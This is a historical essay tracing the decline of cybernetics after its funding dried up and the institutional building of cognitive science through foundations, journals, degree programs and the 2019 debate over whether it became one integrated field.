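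Civilian sponsors, whom the amendment did not bind, were no more willing to help. In February 1972 the group asked the National Science Foundation for $917,841 over four years to develop computer systems that would help citizens solve social problems. The researchers imagined terminals that would take questions in ordinary language and add each one to the database. Anonymous reviewers of the laboratory's later proposals disliked them for different reasons. One, who studied the physiology of perception, thought the machines could not handle the known range of human perception. Another wanted a different programming language, a third doubted that research on cognition would be of social use, and a fourth called the proposal he had read "incredible".

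Müller takes these reviews as evidence that specialists treat interdisciplinary work badly. The reviewers may also have been right that the task was difficult, although von Foerster still thought in 1999 that his chances of success had been extremely good. The laboratory's growing interest in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, cannot have helped its case. Müller estimates that its later publications were less often useful in practice than its earlier ones. But the Air Force had paid for abstract work on logic and "mind-like behavior" throughout the 1960s, so this interest became a serious handicap only after the sympathetic officials had gone.

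Von Foerster's retirement came too late to have caused the decline. By August 1972 he was paying his one remaining assistant himself. In May 1973 the last government office that had not yet refused him funding turned him down, and he told his wife that he did not want to teach introductory electrical engineering at his age. He decided to leave in 1974, with twelve graduate students still to look after. Umpleby dates his retirement to 1976. The loss of grants best explains when the laboratory failed. It had little to keep it going without them because it relied on one professor and had no teaching program.

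### Soviet money and an American society

Cybernetics had state support in the Soviet Union that it lacked in Illinois. Umpleby writes that the Soviet government funded it generously, and that some people there expected it to provide the theory for running a centrally planned economy. The historian Slava Gerovitch describes how the state also gave the field official councils, and how people came to apply the label to almost everything. If a government funds whatever goes by a certain name, researchers in many fields have a reason to adopt the name, even if they share no problems or methods.

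Soviet spending alarmed some American officials. During the 1960 presidential campaign, politicians had talked about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and soon there was also talk of a "cybernetics gap". A luncheon club in Washington, whose members worked for organizations such as the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA and IBM, founded the American Society for Cybernetics (ASC) in 1964. Umpleby thinks the society's founding owed more to the Cold War than to any wish to continue the Macy conferences. The National Science Foundation helped the ASC start the *Journal of Cybernetics*.

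Mead assessed the field in a talk at the society's first conference, published in the 1968 proceedings. She recalled that the founders had hoped for a language abstract enough to cross disciplinary boundaries, and had expected to use it for real interdisciplinary research. Instead, she said, "the whole thing fragmented." Wiener's book had fascinated intellectuals, but its ideas had not become a general way of thinking. She suggested that cyberneticians apply what they knew about communication to how they communicated with each other.

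They made little progress on this in the next decade. In the early 1970s, the society's officers quarreled with the publisher of their journal, took the dispute to arbitration and lost. The journal continued without them and published mostly engineering papers, just as the society was turning toward biology and social science. A conflict among the officers in Washington then led to a rival American Cybernetics Association in Philadelphia, and in the late 1970s the ASC held no meetings at all. The two organizations eventually merged, keeping the ASC's name and the Association's bylaws, but the society usually had fewer than 400 members.

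For three years in the late 1970s, a government grant allowed Umpleby and other cyberneticians and systems theorists across the country to hold discussions by computer, years before most academics had email. The group again depended on a single outside source of money, and when the grant ran out, its members' universities would not pay the telephone charges.

### Second-order cybernetics

At the society's 1974 meeting in Philadelphia, von Foerster introduced the term "second-order cybernetics". In ordinary, or first-order, cybernetics, researchers study a system from the outside. For example, an engineer who draws a diagram of a heating system decides that it consists of a thermostat, a furnace and a room, and that its purpose is to keep the room at 20 degrees, but the engineer does not appear in the diagram. A second-order cybernetician would include the engineer and ask why the engineer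 drew the boundary there, whose purpose the diagram describes and how observing the system affects it. Gordon Pask, a British visitor to the BCL, distinguished the purpose of a model from the purpose of the modeler.

The idea is easiest to apply where the observer clearly affects what is observed. A family may argue less when a therapist is in the room, for example, so a description of its behavior in therapy is incomplete without the therapist. In his lecture *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, von Foerster contrasted an independent observer who watches the world go by with a participant in the give and take of human relations. Many of his followers also accepted constructivism, the view that people construct their knowledge of the world instead of receiving a picture of it.

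Family therapists found the doctrine useful, and the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann made several of von Foerster's ideas central to his theory of social systems. Natural scientists were less receptive. In Illinois ECE's *Conferences remember Biological Computer Laboratory*, Umpleby argues that no science can leave the observer out, because an observer makes every statement, and recalls that scientists in the 1970s strongly resisted this idea. They had some reason to, since a chemist can accept it and go on measuring exactly as before. A principle that applies equally to all sciences does not suggest a particular experiment in any of them, and without solved problems to imitate, students could learn only a point of view.

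The journalist Kevin Kelly described another difficulty in *Out of Control* (1994), in a passage that Scrivener's *What Ever Happened to Cybernetics?* (2003) reproduces. Once researchers include the observer, they can also include an observer of that observer, and so on without end. According to Kelly, therapists videotaped their patients, sociologists taped the therapists watching the tape, and then the sociologists taped themselves.

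At a 1987 conference in St. Gallen, Switzerland, the ASC's members decided to concentrate almost exclusively on second-order cybernetics. Membership fell to about a hundred, though interest in Europe was strong. The society had become more united, at least partly because people with other interests had left. By the early 1990s, after almost twenty years of promoting a scientific revolution, some remaining members wanted to move on to what they called, in Kuhn's phrase, "normal science".

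### Explanations of the decline

Malapi-Nelson (2015) notes that people usually explain the collapse of cybernetics by outside causes such as lack of funding, but looks for a philosophical cause in the movement's understanding of what a machine is. One of Kelly's theories follows the usual explanation, holding that AI took the money and the graduate students, and the rest of the cybernetic agenda withered. This may well describe what happened to some laboratories, but it does not explain the fragmentation, because Mead declared the field fragmented before the Mansfield Amendment, when the BCL still had several military sponsors. The Soviet case also suggests that generous funding alone cannot hold a field together. AI had both concentrated funding and a narrower problem, so comparing it with cybernetics cannot show which mattered more.

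Kelly also blames the computers of the time. Cyberneticians needed to explore their ideas freely on a machine at full power, but universities rationed access to their mainframes. This could explain why so much of the theory went untested, though AI researchers also used computers of that era.

Umpleby puts more weight on education. A few American universities started programs in cybernetics, but these usually closed when their founders retired or died, which he blames on universities being built around established disciplines. Universities could have taught the subject from an existing textbook. Scrivener, answering Kelly's doubt that anyone had ever written a formal one in English, points to Ashby's, which a course at the University of California, Santa Cruz, was using in 1975. Universities did make room for computer science, which was becoming a discipline in the same years. Many employers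 wanted people who understood computers, while it was less obvious what job a graduate in cybernetics would do.

Umpleby argues that cybernetics never unified because cyberneticians never agreed on fundamentals. He draws on a dissertation by Eric Dent, which identified eight ways in which the systems sciences had expanded science after the Second World War, including circular causality, self-organization and attention to the observer. Each group emphasized its own combination, so a question vital to one might not arise for another. An engineer who wanted a stable control loop, for example, had no need to ask who was observing it. The field fragmented as the groups developed separate languages, methods and standards. Dent's scheme describes these differences well, but it does not explain why nobody found a problem important enough to bring the groups back together.

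A more favorable explanation is that cybernetics disappeared because it succeeded. Practitioners in engineering, computing, management and family therapy took what they needed from it and had no further use for the label. This is convincing for feedback control, which engineers went on teaching and improving, but less so where later researchers had to rediscover the ideas. Umpleby's example is complex systems research at the Santa Fe Institute, where researchers rarely refer to cybernetics. He attributes such reinvention to the lack of university programs that could have passed on the earlier work.

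## How cognitive science was built: the Harvard center, the Sloan program and the society

The founders of cognitive science took some of their ideas from Wiener and from the same wartime engineering as the cyberneticians. Unlike the cyberneticians, they eventually secured lasting degree programs and a few departments in American universities. They also started from a more specific claim about the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Science*, researchers in several fields began in the mid-1950s to develop theories in which thinking consists of computational procedures operating on mental representations.

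### Thinking as computation

A representation stands for something else, as the word "stop" on a road sign stands for an action. A computation turns one representation into another by following rules that depend only on the form of the symbols. In logic, for example, someone who has established *p* can infer "*q* or *p*", whatever the two statements are about. In *History and core themes*, Abrahamsen and Bechtel describe the early models of the mind as chains of such steps, in which each new representation triggers another rule until no more rules apply.

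This was a break with behaviorism, then the dominant school of experimental psychology in the United States. Behaviorists argued that nobody can publicly observe a mental event, so a scientific psychology had to study behavior. In *The cognitive revolution*, the psychologist George Miller (2003) recalls that as a graduate student at Harvard in the early 1940s he learned to translate his ideas into the behaviorists' vocabulary, in which perception became "discrimination" and memory became "learning".

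By September 1956 George Miller had stopped pretending to be a behaviorist. On the second day of a symposium on information theory at MIT, he described a limit on immediate memory of about seven items, and a way around it that he called "chunking". Abrahamsen and Bechtel give the digits 149217761860 as an example. Twelve digits are too many for most people to repeat after hearing them once, but someone who notices that they form three familiar dates (1492, 1776 and 1860) can easily remember the dates and turn them back into digits.

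Both listeners hear the same digits, so a description of the stimulus cannot explain why only one succeeds. A behaviorist could point out that the successful listener had once learned some history, but to explain why this helps, a psychologist has to say what the listener does with the digits.

Two other talks that day treated different abilities in the same way. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented the Logic Theorist, the first working AI program, which found proofs in logic by applying rules to strings of symbols. The linguist Noam Chomsky treated a grammar as an abstract machine that generates the sentences of a language. For example, one rule might replace the symbol for a sentence with symbols for a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and further rules replace those until only words are left.

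Miller left the symposium with a conviction, "more intuitive than rational", that experimental psychology, linguistics and the computer simulation of thought were pieces of a larger whole. He later named that day, September 11, 1956, as the moment cognitive science was conceived. The symposium's first day had been about coding theory, and nobody there thought a new field needed a name.

Miller, Chomsky, Newell and Simon asked which symbols and rules the mind uses rather than how nerve cells implement them, so, unlike the Macy group, they could leave open whether the brain is digital.

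### The Harvard Center for Cognitive Studies

In 1960 Miller founded the Center for Cognitive Studies at Harvard with Jerome Bruner, a psychologist who studied how people's values and expectations affect what they perceive. They formed the center from Bruner's research group, which was already called the Cognition Project. Bruner obtained a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, and a Harvard dean gave them space. By 1965 they were also applying to the National Institutes of Health for money.

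Miller and Bruner both had reasons to want a place outside the departments. Miller told the historian Jamie Cohen-Cole, who studied the center in *Instituting the science of mind* (2007), that war work had forced him and Bruner to become interdisciplinary, and that they had found it exciting and wanted to revive it. Two Harvard sociologists had also blocked Bruner's appointment to their department in 1945 because they thought his interests and methods were too far from their own.

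Over the next twelve years, people who worked at or visited the center included the linguists Chomsky and Roman Jakobson, the mathematicians Benoit Mandelbrot and Seymour Papert, the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, a pediatrician and a historian. Psychologists were still the largest group, making up 15 of the 27 people Cohen-Cole names as examples.

Cohen-Cole finds that the center had two successive research cultures. Its directors and patrons believed that creative scientists search widely for new tools and invent their own, and at first its researchers put much of their effort into exchanging ideas and methods. Several years later, once their work was well under way, they mostly worked in parallel. The center kept its mix of disciplines but had changed from interdisciplinary to multidisciplinary.

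A tool, in Cohen-Cole's sense, can be an instrument, such as the camera Norman Mackworth developed to record where a person is looking, or a procedure, such as the grammar Miller took from Chomsky. In Chomsky's early theory, rules called transformations relate simple sentences to more complicated ones. One transformation turns "The dog chased the cat" into "The cat was chased by the dog", and another makes that sentence negative. Miller used this grammar to make a prediction that psychologists could test. If people carry out these steps in their heads, each extra transformation should make a sentence harder to handle. In 1962, he reported that sentences with more transformations were harder to process and remember.

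Cohen-Cole compares this trade to a bazaar in Sefrou, Morocco, that the anthropologist Clifford Geertz studied. Goods there are not standardized, and reliable information about them is scarce, so buyers learn about them by forming close relationships with particular sellers and bargaining at length. A new research technique is similarly hard to assess. A psychologist can't easily tell from a linguist's paper which parts of a grammar might correspond to a mental process, and may have to spend months talking to the linguist to find out.

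The comparison also suggests why the trade in tools declined. Once researchers know what a technique can do, they can use it on their own, just as a shopper can buy a labeled tin at a fixed price without knowing the grocer. If that happened at Harvard, the researchers stopped exchanging tools partly because they had found some that worked.

The grammar turned out to be less useful than it first seemed. Later experiments on transformations gave mixed results, and by 1970 even cognitive scientists who favored Chomsky had concluded that the relation between his grammar and the mental processing of sentences was more abstract than they had thought. Abrahamsen and Bechtel add that Chomsky influenced many people outside linguistics but took very little from them.

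Miller considers the center a success because its young graduates became important psychologists who were not afraid of words like "mind" and "memory". This was a success for psychology in particular. Ulric Neisser, a frequent visitor, published *Cognitive Psychology* in 1967, which named the subfield and introduced the next generation of students to it. By 1970 the subfield had a journal with the same title. Psychologists could therefore make a career of studying the mind within their own discipline before cognitive science had any institutions.

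### The Sloan Foundation's program

The wider field did not yet have an agreed name. Harvard researchers called it cognitive studies, those at what is now Carnegie Mellon University called it information-processing psychology, and a group in La Jolla, California, called it cognitive science. Miller thinks the name did not matter until 1976, when the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation became interested. Sloan had just completed a successful program for neuroscience, then a new field, and two of its vice presidents wanted to bridge the gap between brain and mind next. They named this step "cognitive science".

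The program soon became broader. In 1977 Miller learned that Kenneth Klivington, who worked at the Sloan Foundation, had been talking to AI researchers at MIT and might recommend an investment in AI. Miller admits that he lobbied against this. He argued that Sloan's money would go toward buying computers and that AI was only part of a much larger movement involving at least six disciplines. He regarded psychology, linguistics and computer science as central, and neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy as peripheral. Critics had been saying that the foundation had become part of MIT's endowment, so its officers also had a non-scientific reason to prefer a broad field.

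The foundation assembled a committee from the various disciplines to report on the state of cognitive science in 1978 and recommend what to do. It met once, in Kansas City. Each member knew their own field and had heard of two or three interesting findings in the others. After some hours they became unwilling to judge one another's subjects. In the end each summarized their own field, and Miller and his fellow editors, Samuel Jay Keyser and Edward Walker, "patched together a report".

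Its only figure, which became famous, placed the six disciplines at the corners of a hexagon and drew a line between two of them wherever researchers were already combining the tools of both. The committee drew lines for eleven of the fifteen possible pairs. Psycholinguistics joined psychology to linguistics, for example, and studies of the brain's evolution joined anthropology to neuroscience. Cybernetics, whose proponents had once promised a common language for all the sciences, was the line between computer science and neuroscience.

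The disciplines were also supposed to share an objective, which Miller describes as discovering what the human mind can represent and compute, and how the brain's structure and function make this possible. The second part of that objective depended on neuroscience, which he had placed on the periphery.

A second committee of experts reviewed the report, and Sloan accepted it but never published it. The Cambridge textbook *Cognitive Science*, now in its third edition, criticizes the committee for compiling separate summaries, a poor model for an interdisciplinary field. It argues that the report's hexagon diagram shows only a collection of traditional disciplines. Philosophers share standard problems and psychologists share experimental techniques, but the diagram does not identify anything that would similarly unite cognitive scientists. The textbook also objects that the report treated neuroscience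 as a single discipline, when its branches study everything from molecules to whole brains.

The textbook allows that the hexagon may have described the field well enough when the committee drew it. It probably did show which pairs of disciplines were working together, but a field can have many such pairs without a common center. A psycholinguist timing how quickly people understand sentences and an anthropologist comparing fossil skulls both have a place on the hexagon, even though they need not share a method or a problem.

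Sloan then gave grants to several universities, including the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), on the condition that they use the money to promote communication between disciplines. A smaller grant went to Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell's medical school, who used it to start what became cognitive neuroscience. Miller does not say how much the program cost. In his view, its main achievement was to make many scholars familiar with other disciplines and tolerant of them. Seminars and symposia flourished for several years. Sloan did not follow the program with another.

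The condition on the grants resembles the Macy Foundation's faith in conversation. But Sloan paid for centers as well as meetings, and many of the people it brought together already stated their theories in the same computational terms.

### A journal, a society and degrees

The term "cognitive science" first appeared in print in 1975, in two books, one of them by a group of psychologists at UCSD. The journal *Cognitive Science* followed in 1977. In their chapter *Cognitive Science*, Schunn, Crowley and Okada quote the journal's original subtitle, "A multidisciplinary journal of artificial intelligence, psychology, and language", which named only three subjects. Computer scientists or psychologists wrote every article in the first volume, and most articles were about computational models.

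Roger Schank, an AI researcher who played a central part in the journal's early years, did the kind of work it was meant for. He and the psychologist Robert Abelson proposed that people store common experiences as "scripts". A restaurant script has roles, such as the diner and the server, and scenes, such as entering, ordering, eating and leaving. Given only that a man ordered a steak and later left the restaurant, a program with this script can infer that he ate the steak. Psychologists then designed experiments around scripts to study how people remember and understand stories. The same formalism was therefore useful both for building programs and for testing human subjects, whereas the feedback loop had rarely been useful to the Macy group in this way.

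Two psychologists and an AI researcher founded the Cognitive Science Society in 1979. UCSD used part of its Sloan grant to hold the society's first annual meeting in La Jolla that year. In 1980 the society took over the journal and supplied it to all members. The meeting had peer review from 1983 and grew until the early 1990s, when it leveled off at about 140 papers and posters and 500 people. In 1984 the journal merged with *Cognition and Brain Theory*, which had published more neuroscience and philosophy. From 1988 the journal's subtitle listed five disciplines in alphabetical order, presumably so that none would seem more important than the others.

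Universities had begun to teach the subject earlier. Stillings (1993), in *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science*, dates the first formal programs to about 1970 and mentions the University of Chicago and Hampshire College. But a biography of the philosopher Margaret Boden on Robohub credits her with helping to develop the world's first academic program in cognitive science, at the University of Sussex. Sloan also paid for three conferences on teaching the subject. The first textbooks appeared in the late 1980s.

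Anyone who wanted to start a program usually had to negotiate with several departments. The departments feared losing students, money, space and new appointments, and the staff involved sometimes worried that taking part would hurt their chances of tenure. Even so, the United States had more than 40 undergraduate programs by 1993. Only a few universities, including Brown, MIT and UCSD, had a department of cognitive science. Most of the others ran the program jointly and relied heavily on courses that departments already taught. A joint program was less likely than von Foerster's laboratory to close when one professor retired, but students who learned psychology from psychologists and programming from computer scientists had to combine the two largely by themselves.

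Stillings was reporting on a National Science Foundation workshop held in May 1993 and a survey of 15 programs. Most of the programs required courses in several of the disciplines and in methods such as logic, statistics and programming, and most had an introductory course that tied the subject together. The workshop participants still thought the field needed stronger national agreement on what every student should learn. They also suspected that too few students were taking the degree to supply graduate programs with researchers. More universities have started programs since then, and there are more than ninety worldwide, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

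The subject was also hard to teach because it was changing as universities learned to teach it. Early courses often presented computation over symbols as the foundation of the whole field. In June 1979, the year of the society's first meeting, a small conference at UCSD helped revive research on artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections between simple units instead of following explicit rules. By the early 1990s these networks had an established place in the field. Many teachers had trained before the revival and had to learn the material themselves.

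### The McDonnell–Pew program

In 1989 two other foundations returned to Sloan's original idea of connecting brain and mind, and tried to establish cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain carries out mental functions, as a new field. For its first three decades, the James S. McDonnell Foundation had mostly donated to schools, hospitals and charities in St. Louis. According to The Scientist's *McDonnell Out Shopping For Neuroscience Bargains*, as the foundation's research budget grew, it looked for areas where its money would have the greatest effect. It chose cognitive neuroscience and joined with the Pew Charitable Trusts to fund it. According to Dupont's *New Funding For Cognitive Neuroscience*, they set aside $12 million for the first three years, and one of their main aims was to support outstanding postdoctoral researchers who were short of money.

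More than a dozen universities competed for the main grants. Pennisi's *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* reported that the foundations planned to give six institutions $1.2 million each over three years, but they chose eight. The Los Angeles Times' *La Jolla Institutions to Create Brain Research Center* lists Arizona, Dartmouth, Johns Hopkins, the Montreal Neurological Institute, Oregon, Oxford, MIT and a partnership in La Jolla between UCSD, the Scripps clinic and the Salk Institute. The La Jolla grant would support eight graduate students and four postdoctoral fellows, which meant that much of the money went into training people who would start their careers in the new field.

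Sloan had asked its grantees to communicate across disciplines, whereas the McDonnell-Pew Program asked for a particular kind of research. It refused to support descriptions of psychological functions that ignored the underlying brain mechanisms, or neuroscience that had no bearing on psychology. It also offered smaller grants for interdisciplinary training and for starting joint projects. Linguists and philosophers could still qualify, but only if they were willing to work on the brain, so a linguist who wanted to compare the grammars of two languages would have needed other funding.

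New instruments gave psychologists and neuroscientists a practical reason to work together. PET scanners could show which areas of the brain were active during a task, and electrodes on the scalp could record the timing of a response to within milliseconds. A scan of someone reading aloud is hard to interpret alone, because reading aloud involves seeing letters, recognizing words and speaking. A psychologist can design a second task that leaves out one of these steps, and comparing the two scans then suggests where in the brain that step takes place. The comparison is only as good as the theory of how the two tasks differ, so the work requires the psychologist's analysis as well as the neuroscientist's scanner. Laboratories with similar equipment can also repeat each other's experiments.

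The foundations renewed at least some of the centers. Arizona received a further $1,022,510, according to the James S. McDonnell Foundation's grant record *McDonnell-Pew Program for Cognitive Neuroscience 'Center' renewal support*. The first center had been Gazzaniga's at Dartmouth. The foundations continued to support him when he moved to the University of California, Davis, with a one-year grant of $480,000 there in 1993, according to the record *Renewal for McDonnell-Pew Program in Cognitive Neuroscience Center*. Both the Sloan and McDonnell-Pew programs supported Gazzaniga, who had started in the field with one of Sloan's smaller grants.

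Cognitive neuroscience grew into a large field. In 1993, Stillings already described its mix of cognitive models, careful experiments and brain measurements as very productive, and the Cambridge textbook reports that most cognitive scientists now consider the study of the brain central to their subject. It is unclear how much of this growth the foundations caused. They began paying for centers just as brain imaging was becoming practical, and the scanners would probably have attracted psychologists and neuroscientists without the foundations' money. The training grants may have mattered more, because they produced researchers who could both design the experimental tasks and interpret the brain scans.

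## Whether cognitive science became one field

By 2019 cognitive science had a society, two journals, an annual conference and dozens of degree programs. That year Rafael Núñez, a cognitive scientist at UCSD, and five colleagues argued in *What happened to cognitive science?* that it had still not become a field in its own right. They said that its founders had wanted a single science with "a cohesive subject matter, complementary methods and integrated theories", but that it had never developed these and psychology was absorbing it. Eleven commentaries followed, and Núñez and colleagues answered them in 2020.

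### Four indicators

Núñez and colleagues first examined the departmental affiliations of everyone who had written for the journal *Cognitive Science* since 2000, covering 1,020 articles. Coltheart (2023) quotes the results in *Psychology is – and should be – central to cognitive science*. Psychology accounted for more than half of the affiliations, computer science for 8.5 percent, neuroscience for 7 percent, philosophy for 3 percent and anthropology for 1 percent. Departments and programs in cognitive science itself accounted for less than 10 percent.

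They then examined which journals cited *Cognitive Science*, and which it cited, in 2000, 2007 and 2014. Psychology journals dominated each time, neuroscience had a weak presence, and anthropology and philosophy were almost entirely absent. The group shrank by 23 percent over the period and lost its computer science journals.

The other two indicators came from universities. The faculty's doctoral training varied widely between departments, leaning toward psychology at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, linguistics at Johns Hopkins and neuroscience at Central European University. The programs also had no consistent curriculum. None required a course in anthropology, one of the six disciplines in the Sloan report, and none of the faculty had a background in it.

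Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, points out that the university data suggest a lack of coherence, while the publication data suggest a lack of diversity. Both can be true, since each department may choose its own mix of disciplines while the journal they share comes to publish mostly psychology.

However, an author's department is only a rough guide to which disciplines the work draws on. Coltheart's example is a 1968 study of how people understand complex sentences, by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, the psychologist Merrill Garrett and the linguist Thomas Bever. They took their theory from Chomsky's linguistics and tested it with psychological methods, such as asking people to reassemble scrambled sentences. The study would have combined the same two disciplines even if all three had worked in a psychology department. The low figure for cognitive science departments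 is also weak evidence, because few universities have one.

### Trees, networks and the example of physics

Núñez and colleagues sorted the journals by hierarchical cluster analysis, a method Schunn criticizes. It groups the journals with the most similar citations, then joins those groups until all the journals are in one tree. Schunn expects it to put *Cognitive Science* on the psychology branch, because most of the journal's authors trained in psychology and cite the work they know. In the published trees, the large clusters joined only at high levels of dissimilarity, which suggests that a tree fitted the data poorly. The same trees showed that the field's core journals had moved closer together and further from traditional cognitive psychology, whereas absorption into psychology should have brought them closer to it.

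In a network of journals linked by citations, a journal's betweenness measures how often it lies on the shortest route between two other journals. If psychologists and computer scientists rarely cite each other's journals but both cite *Cognitive Science*, it will lie on many of the shortest routes between those journals. According to *Dynamic Animations of Journal Maps* (2009), the betweenness of *Cognitive Science* in 2004 was 30.3 percent. The next highest was 5.1 percent, for the *Annual Review of Psychology*.

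This result probably overstates the journal's importance, because the network included only journals with citation links to it. *The Import and Export of Cognitive Science* (2009) acknowledges this limitation and adds that the four journal categories that most influenced *Cognitive Science* were all related to psychology. The journal could therefore take most of its ideas from psychology and still be an important link between psychology and other fields.

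The long-term trend better supports Núñez and colleagues. In *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level*, Leydesdorff and Goldstone (2014) traced the sources cited by articles in *Cognitive Science* over three decades. They found that an interdisciplinary space took shape in the 1980s and developed in the 1990s, but the journal's sources moved back into cognitive psychology in the 2000s.

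Schunn also thinks that Núñez and colleagues judged the field by the standards of physics. An introductory physics course mostly covers material that is over a century old and undisputed. Psychology itself would fail this test, because psychologists have studied forgetting since 1880 and still disagree about whether memories mainly decay or interfere with one another.

Cognitive scientists inherit such disputes. A psychologist who believes that much of the mind is innate will naturally work with linguists, while one who emphasizes learning from experience may prefer computer scientists. Departments can also specialize to compete for students and money. If they all relied on neuroscience, a cut in its funding would damage them all. These are good reasons for departments to differ, and they explain why the field has no common curriculum, but they don't show that it has agreed on anything else.

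### What the founders wanted

The charge of failure depends partly on what the founders were trying to do. For *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* (2019), Gentner sent the article to two of the society's three founders and asked whether it described their aims correctly. Donald Norman replied that he had "most definitely" not believed there would ever be a single coherent view of cognition. No discipline has one, he said, not even physics, and he could not imagine a theory that covered both nerve cells and the role of metaphor in thought. Allan Collins had not considered the question at the time and doubted that the other founders had. He said they had thought that AI, psychology and computational linguistics dealt with related issues, and that a journal about the connections between them would be useful.

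Norman and Collins recalled their intentions forty years later, after reading an article that called the result a failure. But the journal's original subtitle described it as multidisciplinary, which supports their account. Cooper (2019), in *Multidisciplinary Flux and Multiple Research Traditions Within Cognitive Science*, also argues that many early researchers never intended to create an integrated field. Others, such as George Miller, had hoped for a more unified one.

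However, the founders' accounts are only a partial answer to the criticism. Physicists have no theory of everything, but they largely agree on what a student should learn first. The differences between cognitive science degree programs suggest that cognitive scientists have no such agreement.

### Psychology's share

Gentner rejects the claim that the field failed but agrees that psychology has become far too dominant. In 1978 psychologists wrote about a quarter of the papers in the journal's first two issues of the year, and in 2008 they wrote over half. In 2010 Gentner extended this trend and predicted that psychology would completely take over cognitive science by 2038.

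Cooper's figures on submissions to the journal, which Gentner quotes, suggest that psychology's growth has stopped:

| Field chosen by the authors | 2002–2006 | 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 78.0% | 70.7% |
| Linguistics | 21.3% | 25.2% |
| AI and computer science | 25.3% | 11.6% |

The columns add up to more than 100 percent because authors can choose any number of the nine listed fields, including none. A paper on how children learn verbs, for example, might count toward both psychology and linguistics. *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science* (Abburu and Mukherjee, 2024) gives Cooper's first period as 2002–2008 instead of 2002–2006, but this does not affect the trend.

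The largest change was the loss of computer science. One reason, according to Gentner, is that many AI researchers now work in industry on projects that do not require them to think about the nature of cognition. In the journal's first issue, Collins had already warned that the editors would be biased against even excellent descriptions of intelligent systems if those descriptions gave no insight into human thought.

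Cooper gave Coltheart newer data, but these show psychology's share of all the fields authors chose, not its share of papers. Psychology received 47.6 percent of 599 choices in 2020 and 45.6 percent of 537 in 2021, so authors chose it for about 68 percent of the 417 papers submitted in 2020 and 62 percent of the 393 submitted in 2021. This looks like a further decline from 70.7 percent, but about one paper in seven had no field, and excluding those papers raises the figures to roughly 80 and 73 percent. The apparent decline may therefore depend on how Cooper treated such papers in the earlier data.

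Abburu and Mukherjee examined what the journals published between 2012 and 2022. Psychology departments supplied 57 percent of first authors in *Cognitive Science* and *Cognition* and 50 percent at the society's conference, compared with 59 percent in *Psychological Science*, a leading psychology journal. By this measure, the two cognitive science journals were almost indistinguishable from a psychology journal. Eight of their ten most common keywords were also among the top ten in two psychology journals. The exceptions were "computational modelling" and "language acquisition".

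Coltheart tried to avoid the problems of counting departments and keywords by reading all 131 papers in the journal's 2021 volume. Of these, 77 drew on more than one of the six disciplines, including 38 that used linguistics and 26 that used AI. The other 54 (41 percent) drew on only one, even though the journal still calls itself multidisciplinary. Coltheart judged that every paper drew on cognitive psychology and proposed replacing the Sloan report's hexagon with a wheel that has psychology at its hub.

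The test for using psychology must have been lenient, because three papers that Coltheart described as purely about linguistics or AI passed it. Coltheart's definition also makes psychology's central place hard to dispute, because a project that combines AI and linguistics counts as cognitive science only if it also draws on psychology to explain how people think.

Studies that use other measures find more mixing of disciplines. *Formalizing Interdisciplinary Collaboration in the CogSci Community* examines who wrote papers together for the society's conference between 2000 and 2019 and how similar their topics were. It concludes that the field became more interdisciplinary. Alaşehir, in *Bilişsel Bilimde Disiplinlerarasılık*, compared the texts of publications and found balanced engagement between psychology, philosophy, linguistics and computer science. These results are compatible with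 the affiliation data, because a psychologist can write with a linguist or use a philosopher's ideas without changing departments. They are better evidence against the claim that the field has lost its diversity than for the claim that it has found a common core.

### Diversity and the 2020 reply

Bender accepts that psychology is overrepresented, but finds more variety in the society's second journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, which began in 2009. In its first ten years, 13 of its 42 special topics included some anthropology. Its editors deliberately recruit work from outside the mainstream, so this variety is a result of editorial policy and isn't evidence of what cognitive scientists usually do.

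The usual measures also miss some of the anthropology. One paper in *Cognitive Science* on beliefs about death and ancestors in Madagascar cited 51 sources. More than half were anthropology, but only two were from anthropology journals, because anthropologists often publish in books. A large increase in such papers would therefore barely show up in citation counts.

Bender mainly argues that a field studying something as hard to understand as the mind should keep several approaches. Counting on the fingers, for example, involves mental representations of number, body movements, and using the hand as a memory aid. A researcher who studies only one of these will have an incomplete theory. Bender compares cognitive science to a family whose members resemble one another without all sharing one feature. Bender makes a good case for combining approaches, but a field gains little from diversity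 if its members don't combine their work.

Núñez and colleagues based their 2020 reply on this difference between multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary work. They wrote that cognitive science began as a multidisciplinary collection of collaborations and has stayed one. They repeated that the field has a marked imbalance between disciplines, no coherent conceptual core and no consistent curriculum, and asked people to judge its condition by data.

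Their reply narrowed the dispute to whether cognitive science should have become more than a meeting place for different disciplines, since Norman and Collins would agree that it began as one. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, say that the field is thriving in both research and education. They may be right, but a multidisciplinary field can thrive without becoming interdisciplinary.

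### Connectionism

Gentner's best evidence for pluralism is connectionism, the use of artificial neural networks to explain mental abilities that most early cognitive scientists had attributed to rules and symbols. Each unit in such a network multiplies each signal it receives by the strength of the connection carrying it, then adds up the results.

Suppose a unit receives two signals of size 1 through connections with strengths of 0.5 and 0.2, for a total of 0.7. If the correct answer is 1, the error is 0.3. A simple learning rule might add a third of that error to each connection, making the strengths 0.6 and 0.3. The total is now 0.9 and the error is 0.1. After many such corrections, a larger network can often give good answers to examples it was not trained on.

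David Rumelhart and James McClelland applied this approach to the past tense of English verbs. A symbolic theory would explain "walked" with a rule that adds "-ed", and "went" with a separate entry in memory. Their network learned regular and irregular verbs with the same connections. For a time it added "-ed" to irregular verbs it had got right before, much as children do when they say "goed".

In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked the whole connectionist approach. They observed that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". One would expect this if the mind combines symbols according to rules, but a network could learn one sentence without the other. Connectionists could train a network on both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a theory that explained why the two abilities always go together in people.

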